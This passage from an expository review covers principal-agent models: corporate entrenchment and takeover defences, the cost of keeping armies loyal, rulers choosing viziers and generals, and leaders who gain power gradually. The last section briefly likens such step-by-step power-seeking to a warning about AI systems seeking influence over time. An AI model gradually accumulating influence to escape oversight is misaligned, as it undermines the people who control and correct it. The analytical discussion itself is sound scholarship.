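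Principals can also try to reduce the cost of entrenchment. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that this is why head offices ration capital, giving divisions less than they could profitably invest. Rationing sacrifices some good projects, but it gives head office time to see how a division manager performs before she can commit more money. They also suggest choosing chief executives whose ambitions would lead them to profitable investments, and giving managers generous severance pay or some protection from rivals so that they have less need to entrench themselves.

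An owner may even want a manager to be somewhat entrenched. A manager who accepts lower pay now in return for more later runs the same risk as the inspector who posted a bond, because her employer could invent a reason not to pay. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* derives a contract in which the owner gives the manager some control, because a manager who is hard to fire can trust a promise of deferred pay.

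### Takeover defences and company value

Most of the statistical evidence concerns legal defences, which are easier to count than informal ones such as filing systems and friendships. As hostile takeovers spread in the United States during the 1980s, many companies adopted rules that made them harder. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) scored about 1,500 large companies by how many of 24 provisions weakening shareholders' rights each had. From September 1990 to the end of 1999, an investor who bought shares in companies scoring 5 or less and bet against those scoring 14 or more would have earned 8.5 percent a year more than standard measures of risk would explain.

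High-scoring companies also had a lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. They invested more and made more acquisitions, as one would expect if their managers were overinvesting.

In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) found that six of the 24 provisions accounted for the link with lower company value and stock returns. One is a staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years, so that a buyer cannot replace them all at once. Another is the poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy shares at a discount if someone builds up a large stake without the board's consent. A third is the golden parachute, a large payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. The other three are limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws, and requirements for more than a simple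 majority to approve a merger or to amend the charter. Between 1990 and 2003, companies with none of the six outperformed those with five or six by about 7 percent a year, after adjusting for risk. The other 18 provisions had no detectable link with lower value or returns.

They picked the six mainly because institutional investors had regularly voted against them. Some of those votes came at the end of the period studied, when investors may already have seen which companies did badly, so hindsight may have made the index look more accurate.

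*Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2010) found that the link with returns disappeared after the 1990s. In that decade, the strategy earned an abnormal return of 0.69 percent a month with the 24-provision index and 1.23 percent with the six-provision index. From 2000 to 2008, neither return was statistically distinguishable from zero.

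Entrenchment could still have been doing harm after the returns vanished. Suppose a company would be worth 100 under a good board, but its entrenched managers will waste 10. Investors who don't know this pay 100 for the shares and lose money as the waste comes to light. Once they know, they pay 90 and earn a normal return, although the managers waste as much as before. The later study found evidence of this sort of learning. Until about 2001, the profits of companies with strong shareholder rights surprised investors and analysts more favourably than those of companies with weak rights, but this difference then disappeared. The link between the indices and low Tobin's Q persisted throughout. Some economists had suggested that the returns of the 1990s were a reward for a risk that the standard measures missed, but adding three proposed risk factors could not fully explain why the returns appeared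 and then vanished.

It is much less clear that the defences caused the low values. Gompers and colleagues say they cannot make strong claims about causation, because companies chose their own rules. Managers who expected their companies to do badly may have adopted defences to protect their jobs, though the researchers found no evidence for this. The high-scoring companies may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers found that observable characteristics could explain up to a third of the difference in performance.

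Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell found that companies with high scores in 1990 had lower values at the end of the period, even after controlling for their values in 1990. Companies that added defences also tended to lose value. Neither test rules out the possibility that managers saw a decline coming and adopted defences before investors noticed.

There is also a gap between this evidence and the theory. Shleifer and Vishny left poison pills and staggered boards out of their model because boards approve these defenses knowingly, and the defenses protect any manager, whatever her skills. A low share price also doesn't show how much of the lost value managers took as rent and how much they wasted.

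Bebchuk and colleagues point out that causation may also run both ways. Managers of struggling companies have the most reason to adopt defences, which may then keep away the buyer who would have turned the company around.

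## What it costs to keep an army loyal

A board may lose money by dismissing an entrenched chief executive, but a court will enforce its decision. No court can enforce a government's decision to dismiss its generals, because they command the strongest force in the country. Acemoglu and colleagues work out what such a government has to pay its soldiers, which depends heavily on whether the soldiers expect the government to need them in future.

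### Elite, citizens and soldiers

The country in their model has a small rich elite and a poor majority, and the elite are in power at the start. They want to prevent democracy, because poor voters would tax them to pay for public services that mainly help the poor. To prevent it they need an army, whose soldiers come from the poor majority. Each year under the elite runs as follows:

1. The elite decide whether to have an army, and announce taxes and a wage for soldiers. If they choose not to have one, the country becomes a democracy the next year.
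2. The army's commander decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability q. Success brings permanent military rule. Failure brings a democracy without an army, and the soldiers go back to ordinary work.
3. If the army does not attempt a coup, it can repress the citizens. Repression sometimes fails, and the country then becomes a democracy that still has the elite's army.
4. The government collects taxes and pays the soldiers, unless they attempted a coup.

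In the basic model, the country has no foreign enemies, so a new democracy that inherits an army has no lasting use for soldiers. However, it can disband the army only after a year. During that year, the democracy announces a wage and the commander again decides whether to attempt a coup.

The elite therefore have three options. They can do without an army and accept democracy, build an army and pay it enough to stay loyal, or build an army, pay it nothing and leave it free to attempt a coup.

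### The two no-coup wages

Let M be a soldier's yearly pay under military rule. It is high because a military government collects as much tax as it can, provides no public services and divides the money among the soldiers. Let a be a citizen's yearly income in a democracy, including the value of public services. Everyone values income next year at β times the same income this year, where the discount factor β is below 1, so an income of a every year, starting now, is worth a/(1 − β).

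Soldiers who attempt a coup get nothing this year. From next year they get M for good if they succeed and a for good if they fail. The attempt is therefore worth

C = β[qM + (1 − q)a]/(1 − β).

It is worth this much whether the soldiers rebel against the elite or a new democracy, but the wage that deters them differs.

A loyal soldier in a new democracy gets the wage w this year and a citizen's income from then on, since the democracy will disband the army. The no-coup constraint is w + βa/(1 − β) ≥ C, which simplifies to

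w ≥ βq(M − a)/(1 − β).

A soldier who serves the elite can expect to be in the army next year as well, and could attempt the coup then. The elite's wage only has to make it worth waiting a year, so w + βC ≥ C, or

w ≥ βqM + β(1 − q)a.

This wage does not depend on how often repression fails. If it fails, the new democracy must either buy off the soldiers or face a coup, and the soldiers get C in both cases.

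Take β = 0.9, M = 10 and a = 2.

| Seizure probability q | Yearly wage under a lasting oligarchy | One-off wage in a new democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.16 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 7.2 |
| 0.139 | 2.80 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.24 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 36 |
| 1 | 9 | 72 |

No government can pay more than 10 per soldier, because a military government already collects the most that taxes can raise and gives it all to the army. A new democracy can therefore prevent a coup only if

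q ≤ [(1 − β)/β] × M/(M − a),

which is about 0.139 here. The oligarchy's wage stays below 10 even when a coup is certain to succeed.

At q = 0.1, an attempted coup is worth 25.2 to the soldier, and both governments match that total. The oligarchy pays 2.52 a year forever, which has the same present value. In the democracy, the soldier's later life as a citizen has a present value of 18, so the government has to pay the other 7.2 up front.

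At q = 0.2 the new democracy would need 14.4 per soldier, which it doesn't have. It could easily afford 3.24 a year, and the soldiers would stay loyal if they believed it would keep paying this. Everyone would then be better off, because a coup attempt disrupts the economy. But the soldiers know the democracy won't keep paying, and this commitment problem leads them to attempt a coup even though the country has enough money to prevent it.

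Reputation doesn't make the democracy's promises to the army credible. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same outcome when they let each side's behaviour depend on everything the other has done, because former soldiers have no way to punish the democracy for breaking a promise once it has disbanded the army.

More patient soldiers are harder for a democracy to buy off, because they care more about the years of military rule they would give up. If β were 0.95, the highest q at which the democracy could afford to prevent a coup would fall from 0.139 to 0.066. If β were 0.5, it could afford to prevent one at any q.

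Acemoglu and colleagues show that the citizens of a new democracy prefer to pay the no-coup wage whenever the democracy can afford it, because a coup attempt destroys output at once and a successful one leaves them permanently with high taxes and no public services. The shop owner, by contrast, sometimes did no better by paying his manager than by letting her try to take the stock.

### When the elite want an army

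The elite can always afford a loyal army in this model, but it may not be worth the money. Suppose no government can collect more than 40 percent of income, and that a democracy and a military government would both collect that much. At q = 0.1, a loyal army costs the elite a tax of about 10 percent. Without one, they pay nothing this year and 40 percent from next year on. With these numbers, they build the army as long as repression fails in less than 72 percent of years.

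If a coup were certain to succeed (q = 1), the army would cost 36 percent. For the elite, paying 36 percent from this year is as bad as paying 40 percent from next year, so they would gain nothing from an army even if repression never failed. The soldiers' rent is therefore bounded, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the whole amount the elite would otherwise gain by hiring them.

In the basic model, the elite never choose to have an unpaid army, because it would attempt a coup immediately. The coup would reduce output, and the elite would still end up under a democracy or a military government.

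This changes if coups are possible only in some years. *Online Appendixes for "A Theory of Military Dictatorships"* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni 2009) gives the exact conditions for a version in which the elite are safe from both coups and democracy in some years, but have to set the army's wage before they know whether a year will be safe. If they leave the army unpaid, they stay in power through the safe years at no cost, whereas they have to pay a loyal army every year.

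Suppose q is still 0.1, half of all years are dangerous, and a coup attempt destroys a tenth of that year's output. The table gives the value of each choice to the elite as a multiple of their yearly income before tax.

| Elite's choice | Value |
|---|---|
| No army | 6.40 |
| Unpaid army | 6.64 |
| Paid army, if repression never fails | 8.99 |
| Paid army, if repression fails in nine dangerous years out of ten | 6.59 |

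The elite pay for the army's loyalty when repression works. If repression usually fails, a loyal army gains them little for what they pay, so they knowingly risk a coup instead. They can do this only if years when the army could seize power are common enough, because no one would serve without pay unless they had a chance at power.

This version may make the gamble look better than it is, because it assumes the elite pay the same taxes under a military government as under a democracy and so lose nothing extra when a coup succeeds. In practice, members of an overthrown government often risk prison or exile as well.

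Some elites have welcomed a coup. In Peru in the early 1930s, the upper classes supported one by Colonel Sánchez Cerro because they feared a revolutionary movement. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an elite that leaves a powerful army unpaid may likewise be supporting a coup, but they call this interpretation speculative.

### Inequality

Greater inequality makes an army cheaper for an oligarchy and more expensive for a new democracy. Suppose total output stays the same but the poor earn less, so that a falls from 2 to 1.7. M rises slightly, say to 10.2, because the country loses less output when a poor worker becomes a soldier. At q = 0.1, the oligarchy's wage falls from 2.52 to 2.30, because soldiers would earn less as ordinary citizens after a failed coup, and this outweighs the rise in M. The democracy's wage rises from 7.2 to 7.65, because it has to compensate soldiers for the whole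 gap between military pay and a citizen's income.

The elite of an unequal country are also more likely to build an army, since democracy would tax them more heavily, and where inequality is low enough the elite never build one. But an unequal country's elite may hesitate if they expect the army to overthrow a later democracy and disrupt the economy, so the overall effect of inequality on repression is ambiguous.

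Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Costa Rica. Around 1950 it had about 11 agricultural workers for every farm, compared with 38 in El Salvador and 48 in Guatemala, which suggests that land was shared much more equally in Costa Rica. Its rulers had never shown much interest in a large army, and in 1949 they disbanded the one they had, which a short civil war had shattered. The country has been a stable democracy since. El Salvador and Guatemala both had repressive military dictatorships in the 1950s. The comparison fits the theory, but it covers only a handful of countries, which differ in many other ways, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not test the theory statistically.

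### Oil

Natural resources increase what soldiers can gain by taking power. Suppose the army is a tenth of the population, and the country finds oil worth 1 per person per year. A military government would divide this among the soldiers, raising M from 10 to 20, while a democracy would spend it on everyone, raising a only from 2 to 3. At q = 0.1, the wage a new democracy needs to pay would more than double, from 7.2 to 15.3.

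But the democracy can also tax the oil, and could now pay each soldier up to 20. The highest q it can cope with falls only from 0.139 to 0.131, and no amount of oil would bring it below 0.123. So in this example, the model gives a reason to expect oil to endanger new democracies, but only slightly.

In an oligarchy, oil gives the elite more to protect, but it also gives the army more to gain by seizing power. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the size of the army. In a large army each soldier's share of the oil is small, so above a certain size, more oil can make the elite more willing to use repression.

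Acemoglu and colleagues mention Nigeria, where soldiers took power in 1983 after a period of oil wealth and growing ethnic tension, and again in 1993. They also cite Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that resource-rich African countries were less likely to become or remain democracies.

### Foreign enemies

A foreign enemy makes it easier for a democracy to keep its army loyal, because the democracy then needs the army and the soldiers know it. Suppose the threat ends each year with probability λ, and that the democracy will not disband the army until it does. It can prevent a coup if

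q ≤ (1 − β)(1 − β + βλ)M / [βλ(M − a)].

If λ is 1, the threat is over in a year and the limit is 0.139, as before. If λ is 0.1, the threat lasts ten years on average and the limit rises to 0.264.

At q = 0.2, for example, the new democracy needed 14.4 per soldier and could not pay it. With λ at 0.1, it needs 8.7 a year for as long as the threat lasts, and it can afford that. This is still much more than the oligarchy's 3.24, partly because a country under threat has to keep its army even after a failed coup, so the soldiers can try again.

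Political scientists have often argued that strong armies are bad for young democracies. That is true in the basic model, where a democracy without an army is safe. But when an army is strong because the country depends on it, a promise to keep paying it is easier to believe.

### Choosing how strong to make the army

In the models so far, the elite either have an army of a fixed size or have none. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study a government that knows its decision to build a strong army may affect later coups. According to Amegashie's (2014) summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, a ruler in their two-period model who can commit to the army's pay in the second period pays it an efficiency wage, while a ruler who can't commit keeps the army small to prevent a coup.

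Suppose a strong army is worth 70 more to a government than a weak one, and its soldiers will stay loyal if they can count on being paid 40 next year. If the soldiers trust the government to pay, it builds the strong army and is 30 better off. Otherwise it settles for the weak one, which avoids a coup but leaves the country less well protected than it could be.

Neither the ruler in Besley and Robinson's model nor the new democracy can promise the army future pay. The ruler can avoid a coup by never creating an army strong enough to attempt one, but the new democracy faces a coup because it inherits its army.

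A government can also escape the problem by making the army too strong to disband. *Persistence of Civil Wars* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2009) models an elite that faces a rebellion and chooses among three sizes of army. A small army cannot stage a coup, but it may take many years to defeat the rebels. A medium army defeats them immediately but then expects the government to cut it back, so it seizes power if it gets the chance. A very large army also wins immediately, but the government cannot cut it back afterwards. Its soldiers can therefore trust the government to keep paying them, much as a manager who is hard to fire can trust a promise of deferred pay.

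This trust is expensive because a coup always succeeds in this model, so the very large army has to receive as much each year as it would get by ruling. The government can afford this only because soldiers run the economy badly. If a civilian government could raise 100 in taxes, and incomes would be 20 percent lower under the generals, the soldiers could collect only 80. The government can match that and has 20 left to compensate them for any other benefits of holding power.

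If the rebels are in a remote region and hardly affect the elite's income, the elite may prefer a small army and a long war. Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as one reason civil wars have lasted longer since the Second World War, averaging over four years, compared with about one and a half between 1900 and 1944. They think Mobutu probably kept Zaire's army weak for this reason, whereas Mubarak built an oversized army in Egypt. Marcos built up the Philippine army to fight communist rebels and then faced a coup.

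A ruler may have to offer a weaker army more to keep it loyal. In Amegashie's model, a ruler needs soldiers to defend him against popular revolts as well as to refrain from coups. Suppose that fighting a revolt costs the army 2. If its help lowers the chance that the revolt succeeds from 0.8 to 0.3, the army will fight only if the ruler's survival is worth at least 2/0.5 = 4 to it. A weaker army that can lower the chance only to 0.6 will fight only if his survival is worth at least 2/0.2 = 10. As with the shop manager's bonus, the principal has to offer more when the agent's effort makes less difference.

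A ruler can therefore pay his army enough to prevent a coup and still find that it will not fight for him. Amegashie gives the example of Egypt in 2011. He thinks the army probably would not have removed Mubarak by itself, but it chose not to use force against the crowds who wanted him gone.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that military rule lasts forever, and say that relaxing this assumption would be essential for studying how it ends. Real military governments often end. Turkey, for example, had coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980. A new democracy is in much less danger if its soldiers doubt that they could hold on to power. Suppose that military rule ends each year with a probability of 0.2, and that the soldiers then become ordinary citizens. The wage that a new democracy needs to pay at q = 0.1 falls from 7.2 to 2.6, and the highest q it can cope with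 rises from 0.139 to 0.389.

The model also assumes a light punishment for soldiers whose coup fails. If they earned nothing for the rest of their lives, a new democracy would not have to pay them at all when q was below 0.2, and could afford to keep them loyal up to a q of about 0.31. Above that, the soldiers would be too likely to escape the punishment for the democracy to keep them loyal.

In all these models, a single commander decides for the whole army, and soldiers share the gains equally. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice high-ranking officers would probably gain the most. A small group could also try to take power alone and keep the money. If a tenth of the soldiers could do this, each would get about 100 a year instead of 10. Even if their chance of success was only 0.05, the oligarchy would have to pay 6.21 to every soldier who might join them, compared with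 2.52 when only the whole army could rebel, with a 0.1 chance of success. But plotters have to find each other without the government noticing, and a soldier who doubts that others will join may stay out. The models leave out both difficulties.

Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues' main model holds q fixed, so a government can raise soldiers' pay without making a coup more likely to succeed. This is reasonable if the soldiers spend the money on their families, but less so if the government buys their loyalty with better weapons or more control over their own affairs. Suppose q starts at 0.1 and each unit of pay raises it by half a percentage point. The oligarchy's wage rises only from 2.52 to 2.61, but the new democracy's rises from 7.2 to 11.25, which is more than it can afford. If each unit of pay raised q by two percentage points, it would add 1.44 to the value of a coup to the new democracy's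 soldiers. That is more than the unit itself, so the more the government paid them, the more they would want to overthrow it.

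## Whether a more capable agent is worth the risk

Rulers arm their soldiers despite the danger of a coup because they need protection from other threats. An agent strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The dilemma applies to talent as well as weapons, since a general who is good at winning battles is probably also good at staging a coup. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002.

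In the models below, the ruler partly determines the seizure probability q by choosing how able an agent to hire or how much to give him.

### Viziers who can tell who will win

Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes it as the first model to do so. A ruler hires a vizier, or chief minister, to defend her against an outside challenger. The vizier can betray her by doing nothing. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the challenger is, so he knows better when he would gain by betraying her.

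Suppose, with invented numbers, that challengers are equally likely to be strong or weak. If the vizier betrays the ruler by doing nothing, a strong challenger takes power with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The vizier gets 100 if the challenger wins and nothing if the ruler survives. A vizier who can't tell the challengers apart expects betrayal to succeed half the time, so the ruler can keep him loyal by paying him 50. A vizier who can tell them apart will wait for a strong challenger and expect 90 from betrayal, so the ruler has to pay him 90.

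The abler vizier also saves the ruler money, because he doesn't waste resources preparing for weak challengers. If he saves her 30 on average but must be paid 40 more, she hires the mediocre vizier. A more secure ruler, whom even a strong challenger would overthrow only three times in ten, would have to pay the able vizier 30 and the mediocre one 20. She would hire the able one, since the difference in pay is only 10. In Egorov and Sonin's model too, weak rulers are the most inclined to hire mediocre viziers.

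In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin model a dictator whose repression makes her safer for now but gives her more to lose if she later falls from power. She therefore cares more about her agents' loyalty and less about their competence, and her decisions get worse.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object that a vizier's competence in the 2011 model does not affect the ruler's chance of beating the enemy. If a mediocre vizier made defeat more likely, the ruler would care much less about saving on his pay.

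### A threat that outlasts the coup

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a competent general is better both at defeating outside enemies and at staging a coup. The ruler chooses a general and decides what resources to give him. The general then either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Whoever is in charge of the army after that faces an outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

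Let s be the army's strength, meaning the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability q = s/(s + 1). The army defeats an outside threat of size T with probability s/(s + T). Holding power is worth 1 to the general and serving the ruler is worth b, but he gets either only if the outside threat is defeated. A coup attempt costs him c. It pays if

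[s/(s + T)] × (q − b) > c.

The difference q − b is the agent's average gain from a coup if the army goes on to defeat the threat. A larger threat makes him less likely to receive that gain but doesn't change the cost of the attempt. In Mali, for example, soldiers overthrew the president in 2012 and still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting.

In their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev use 0.25 for b, 0.3 for c, and a general who is 16 times as competent as the ruler.

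| | Mild threat (T = 1) | Grave threat (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Army the ruler would want if she could take loyalty for granted | 3 | 4 |
| Strongest army that stays loyal | 2.19 | 4.48 |
| Army she chooses | 2.19 | 4 |
| Seizure probability q of that army | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Her chance of surviving the threat | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The ruler can safely command an army with an 80% chance of winning a coup when she faces the grave threat. When she faces the mild one, an army with a 75% chance would rebel, so she avoids a coup by keeping the army weaker than she would like.

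In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a foreign enemy helps by making the government's promises to pay the army credible. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler hands over the resources before the general decides, so she doesn't have to promise him anything. McMahon and Slantchev also question why a new democracy could not commit to paying its army, since soldiers it cannot disband overnight remain dangerous. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, the danger lasts only a year.

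In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler always hires the most competent general available. His loyalty depends on his strength, s, and she can offset greater competence by giving him fewer resources. Two generals of equal strength are equally dangerous, but the more competent one costs less to equip. To reach a strength of 2.19, for example, a general of competence 16 needs resources of 0.14, while one of competence 8 needs 0.27.

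The ruler also prefers a general from a group that does well under her rule. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.25, an army of up to 3.61 would stay loyal against the mild threat, and she could have the army of 3 she wanted. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of apartheid South Africa, where only whites could serve in combat roles.

### When only the general knows the danger

A general often knows more than the ruler about how serious a threat is, because assessing threats is part of his job. In the second version of McMahon and Slantchev's model, only the general knows whether the threat is mild or grave, so the ruler has to decide what resources to give him without that information.

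She can play safe by giving him an army of 2.19, which stays loyal whether the threat is mild or grave. But this army defeats a grave threat only 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an army of about 4. If she gives him the larger army and the threat is mild, he attempts a coup that succeeds four times in five. If the coup fails, she has to face the threat without him, so her overall chance of survival in the mild case is only 4 percent. With these numbers, she has to be about 96 percent sure that the threat is grave before she will choose the larger army.

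McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats, causes coups. They cite two studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis, and suggest that war gives a ruler and her generals little reason to disagree about the danger. In a long peace, they can come to disagree. But an army at war may also have fewer opportunities for a coup, and a crisis may make the ruler more popular. Disagreement about threats is hard to measure directly, so these studies don't establish which explanation is right.

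A 2012 study by Jonathan Powell found that better-funded armies staged fewer coups, and that their coups were no more likely to succeed. But McMahon and Slantchev point out that military budgets include both salaries, which make loyal service more attractive, and equipment, which makes a coup easier. Budget data therefore can't show whether a stronger army is more dangerous unless salaries and equipment are counted separately.

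### Armies that stand aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general gets nothing if outsiders win, so he has a strong reason to fight them. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they can let a popular uprising or rebellion succeed and then serve the new government.

In Paine's model, the ruler chooses between a competent army and a weaker, personalist one, whose fortunes depend on her staying in power. When she chooses, she does not know how much the army will value her survival. Once the army knows this, it defends her, attempts a coup or stands aside. An army that seizes power must still defeat outsiders to keep it.

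Invented numbers make the payoffs in Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* easier to follow. Suppose holding power is worth 100 to an army, the ruler's survival is worth 50 to it, and q is 0.3. A competent army defeats the outsiders with probability 0.6, and a personalist army does so with probability 0.4. If a competent army stands aside, it gets 60 under moderate outsiders, who treat it well, but only 10 under radicals. If it fights the outsiders and loses, it gets half as much.

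| | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Value of standing aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent army facing radicals | 32 | 22.1 | 10 |
| Competent army facing moderates | 42 | 42.6 | 60 |
| Personalist army facing either | 20 | 12 | 0 |

The competent army fights the radicals, giving the ruler a 60% chance of survival, but it stands aside for the moderates, and she falls. Against moderates, she would do better with the personalist army, which gives her a 40% chance. Paine finds that rulers choose a competent army only when the outsiders are strong and their victory would be a disaster for the army as well.

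A low risk of a coup does not show that an army is loyal. As the outsiders become more acceptable to a competent army, a coup at first becomes more likely, because the army would lose less if the coup failed. In one version of Paine's results, the risk then falls to zero, because a disloyal army would rather stand aside than attempt a coup. If the outsiders become more acceptable still, the ruler switches to a personalist army. That army has no future without her unless it takes power itself, so the risk of a coup returns.

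### When the agent can become the principal

McMahon and Slantchev treat holding power as a prize of fixed value. But a general who takes power then needs a general of his own. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, a paper in progress by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, includes this in its model. It treats the relationship between dictator and vizier as a relational contract, an agreement that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they gain from continuing it.

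Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that economists have studied relational contracts inside companies for decades while taking for granted who the principal is. A company's staff can't make themselves its owners because the law protects the owners' position, but no third party protects a dictator's position in this way.

In the model, the ruler meets a potential agent whose competence varies at random, and decides whether to recruit him or govern alone. An agent who joins her brings in money, and she rewards him for it. He can also attempt a coup. If it succeeds, the game starts again with him as ruler. Pantoja and colleagues note that a coup is often his only way to leave, because a dictator may imprison or kill an agent who resigns.

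The threat of a coup raises the agent's pay, but it also makes the ruler's promises to him more believable. Unlike the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of a new democracy, a vizier can still respond to a broken promise with a coup, so the ruler has a reason to keep her word.

Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's results appear in an abstract for the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' conference session *Models of Autocracy* (2026). In their model, a competent agent brings in more money but is a greater threat. He also has more reason to attempt a coup, because he would be better at preventing coups once he was in power.

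An example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose that holding power is worth 10 a year. A mediocre vizier who seized it would last four years before someone overthrew him, a middling one six and a brilliant one ten. A vizier whose coup fails gets nothing. If a coup would succeed with probability q, the ruler must therefore pay the vizier q times the value of power to him to keep him loyal. This probability depends on her ability as well as his.

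| | Mediocre vizier | Middling vizier | Brilliant vizier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money he brings in | 15 | 35 | 60 |
| Value of power to him | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Pay required by a weak ruler (q = 0.5, 0.65, 0.8) | 20 | 39 | 80 |
| Pay required by an average ruler (q = 0.2, 0.35, 0.5) | 8 | 21 | 50 |
| Pay required by an able ruler (q = 0.1, 0.2, 0.35) | 4 | 12 | 35 |

The weak ruler would lose money on any of the viziers, so she governs alone. The average ruler does best with the middling vizier, who leaves her with 14 after his pay, compared with 7 from the mediocre one and 10 from the brilliant one. The able ruler hires the brilliant vizier, who leaves her with 25.

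This depends largely on how long each vizier could hold power. If the brilliant one would last only six years, like the middling one, the average ruler could keep him loyal for 30 and would hire him.

If the country finds oil and holding power becomes worth 20 a year, every required payment doubles, while the viziers bring in no more than before. The average ruler would lose money on any of the three, so governs alone, and the able ruler switches from the brilliant vizier to the middling one. Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja likewise find that rulers are more likely to govern alone if they are incompetent and their office is lucrative even without an agent's help.

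Gehlbach names the three outcomes after historical figures. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man during his eight years in power in Uganda, and often served as his own defence minister. Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but no match for Trotsky as a strategist or speaker. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, could risk having an exceptionally able deputy, İsmet İnönü, because he was exceptionally able himself. Gehlbach adds that Atatürk was lucky that such a man was available, and regards partnerships like theirs as rare.

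The historical examples make the results easier to remember, but they don't test the model. Amin may have worked alone because he was suspicious by nature, and Stalin had many reasons to prefer Molotov to Trotsky. A proper test would need to measure how able the candidates were, including those the rulers passed over.

### The agents whom rulers turn down

When the average ruler turns down the brilliant vizier, the country loses the extra 25 he would have brought in. This is a real loss, whereas a vizier's pay only moves money from the ruler to him. As with the shop owner's bonus, refusal also limits the rent, because the ruler pays the middling vizier 21 instead of paying the brilliant one 50.

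The rents that rulers pay can therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable agents would cost. An observer at the average ruler's court would see a vizier who earned 21 and never rebelled. Suppose the best candidate in the country became so able that keeping him loyal would cost 500, but he still brought in only 60. The observer would see no change, because the ruler would keep turning him down. The observer would learn what such an agent costs only if some ruler had to employ one.

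In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler doesn't need to turn down a talented general, because she can limit his resources instead. If the average ruler could cut the brilliant vizier's chance of a successful coup from 0.5 to 0.3 without reducing what he brings in, she could keep him loyal for 30 and have 30 left, more than twice what the middling vizier leaves her. Limiting resources works for a general, who can do little without troops, but it works less well for a vizier whose advantage is that he knows everyone at court and can guess what they will do.

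The ruler also has to know how able a candidate is, and an able candidate may have reason to hide it. The brilliant vizier can pass for a middling one, accept pay of 21, and then attempt a coup worth 50 to him. Suppose that one in five apparently middling candidates is brilliant, and that the average ruler's own position is worth 60 to her. Hiring one of these candidates for 21 gives her an average gain of 5.2 after allowing for coups, and paying enough to keep even a brilliant one loyal would leave her with a loss. A vizier who is certain to be mediocre leaves her with 7, so the possibility of hidden talent is enough to make her choose a less able vizier.

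In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler always hires a general if she faces an outside threat at least as strong as her own guards, because no defence she could organise herself would be worthwhile.

A principal can also refuse a capable agent much more easily before the agent takes up the post than afterwards. Amin, who later ruled without a vizier, was once a general under Milton Obote. Obote came to fear him and demoted him to limit his influence, but Amin overthrew Obote in 1971.

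## Agents who change the rules step by step

Amin overthrew Obote in a single coup. Other agents raise q gradually, in steps too small to count as an attempted seizure. The principal may be able to keep such an agent loyal at every step, but has to offer more each time. Chief executives do something similar when they make themselves more costly to replace, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned of AI systems that seek influence over time. The most developed models are about political leaders. In most of them, the leader is the agent and the group that put him in power is the principal.

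### A leader and his supporters

Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at the expense of his ruling coalition. The coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik explain in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (2016) that this threat can fail because his supporters observe his actions only imperfectly and because of commitment problems.

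An example with invented numbers shows how the threat weakens. Suppose that sharing power is worth 100 to the coalition. If the leader is secretly building up his own power and they let him, they will end up with nothing. They can rebel at a cost of 20. The leader wins the fight with probability q, which leaves them with nothing, and otherwise they keep the 100. If they think he is guilty with probability p, doing nothing is worth 100(1 − p) to them and rebelling is worth 100(1 − q) − 20. They rebel only if

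p > q + 0.2.

When q is 0.3, they have to be more than 50 percent sure of his guilt, and when q is 0.5, more than 70 percent. Once q reaches 0.8, they have nothing to gain from rebelling even if they catch him in the act.

Waiting for better evidence can be the best choice, but it is risky. Suppose q is 0.3 and they are 60 percent sure that the leader is guilty. Rebelling now is worth 50 and doing nothing is worth 40. If they expect to know the truth by next year, waiting is worth 58 on average, because they keep 100 if he is innocent and can still get 30 by rebelling if he is guilty, even though he will have raised q to 0.5 by then. But if next year's signs are no clearer, rebelling will be worth only 38 on average, less than the 40 from doing nothing, so they will let him carry on.

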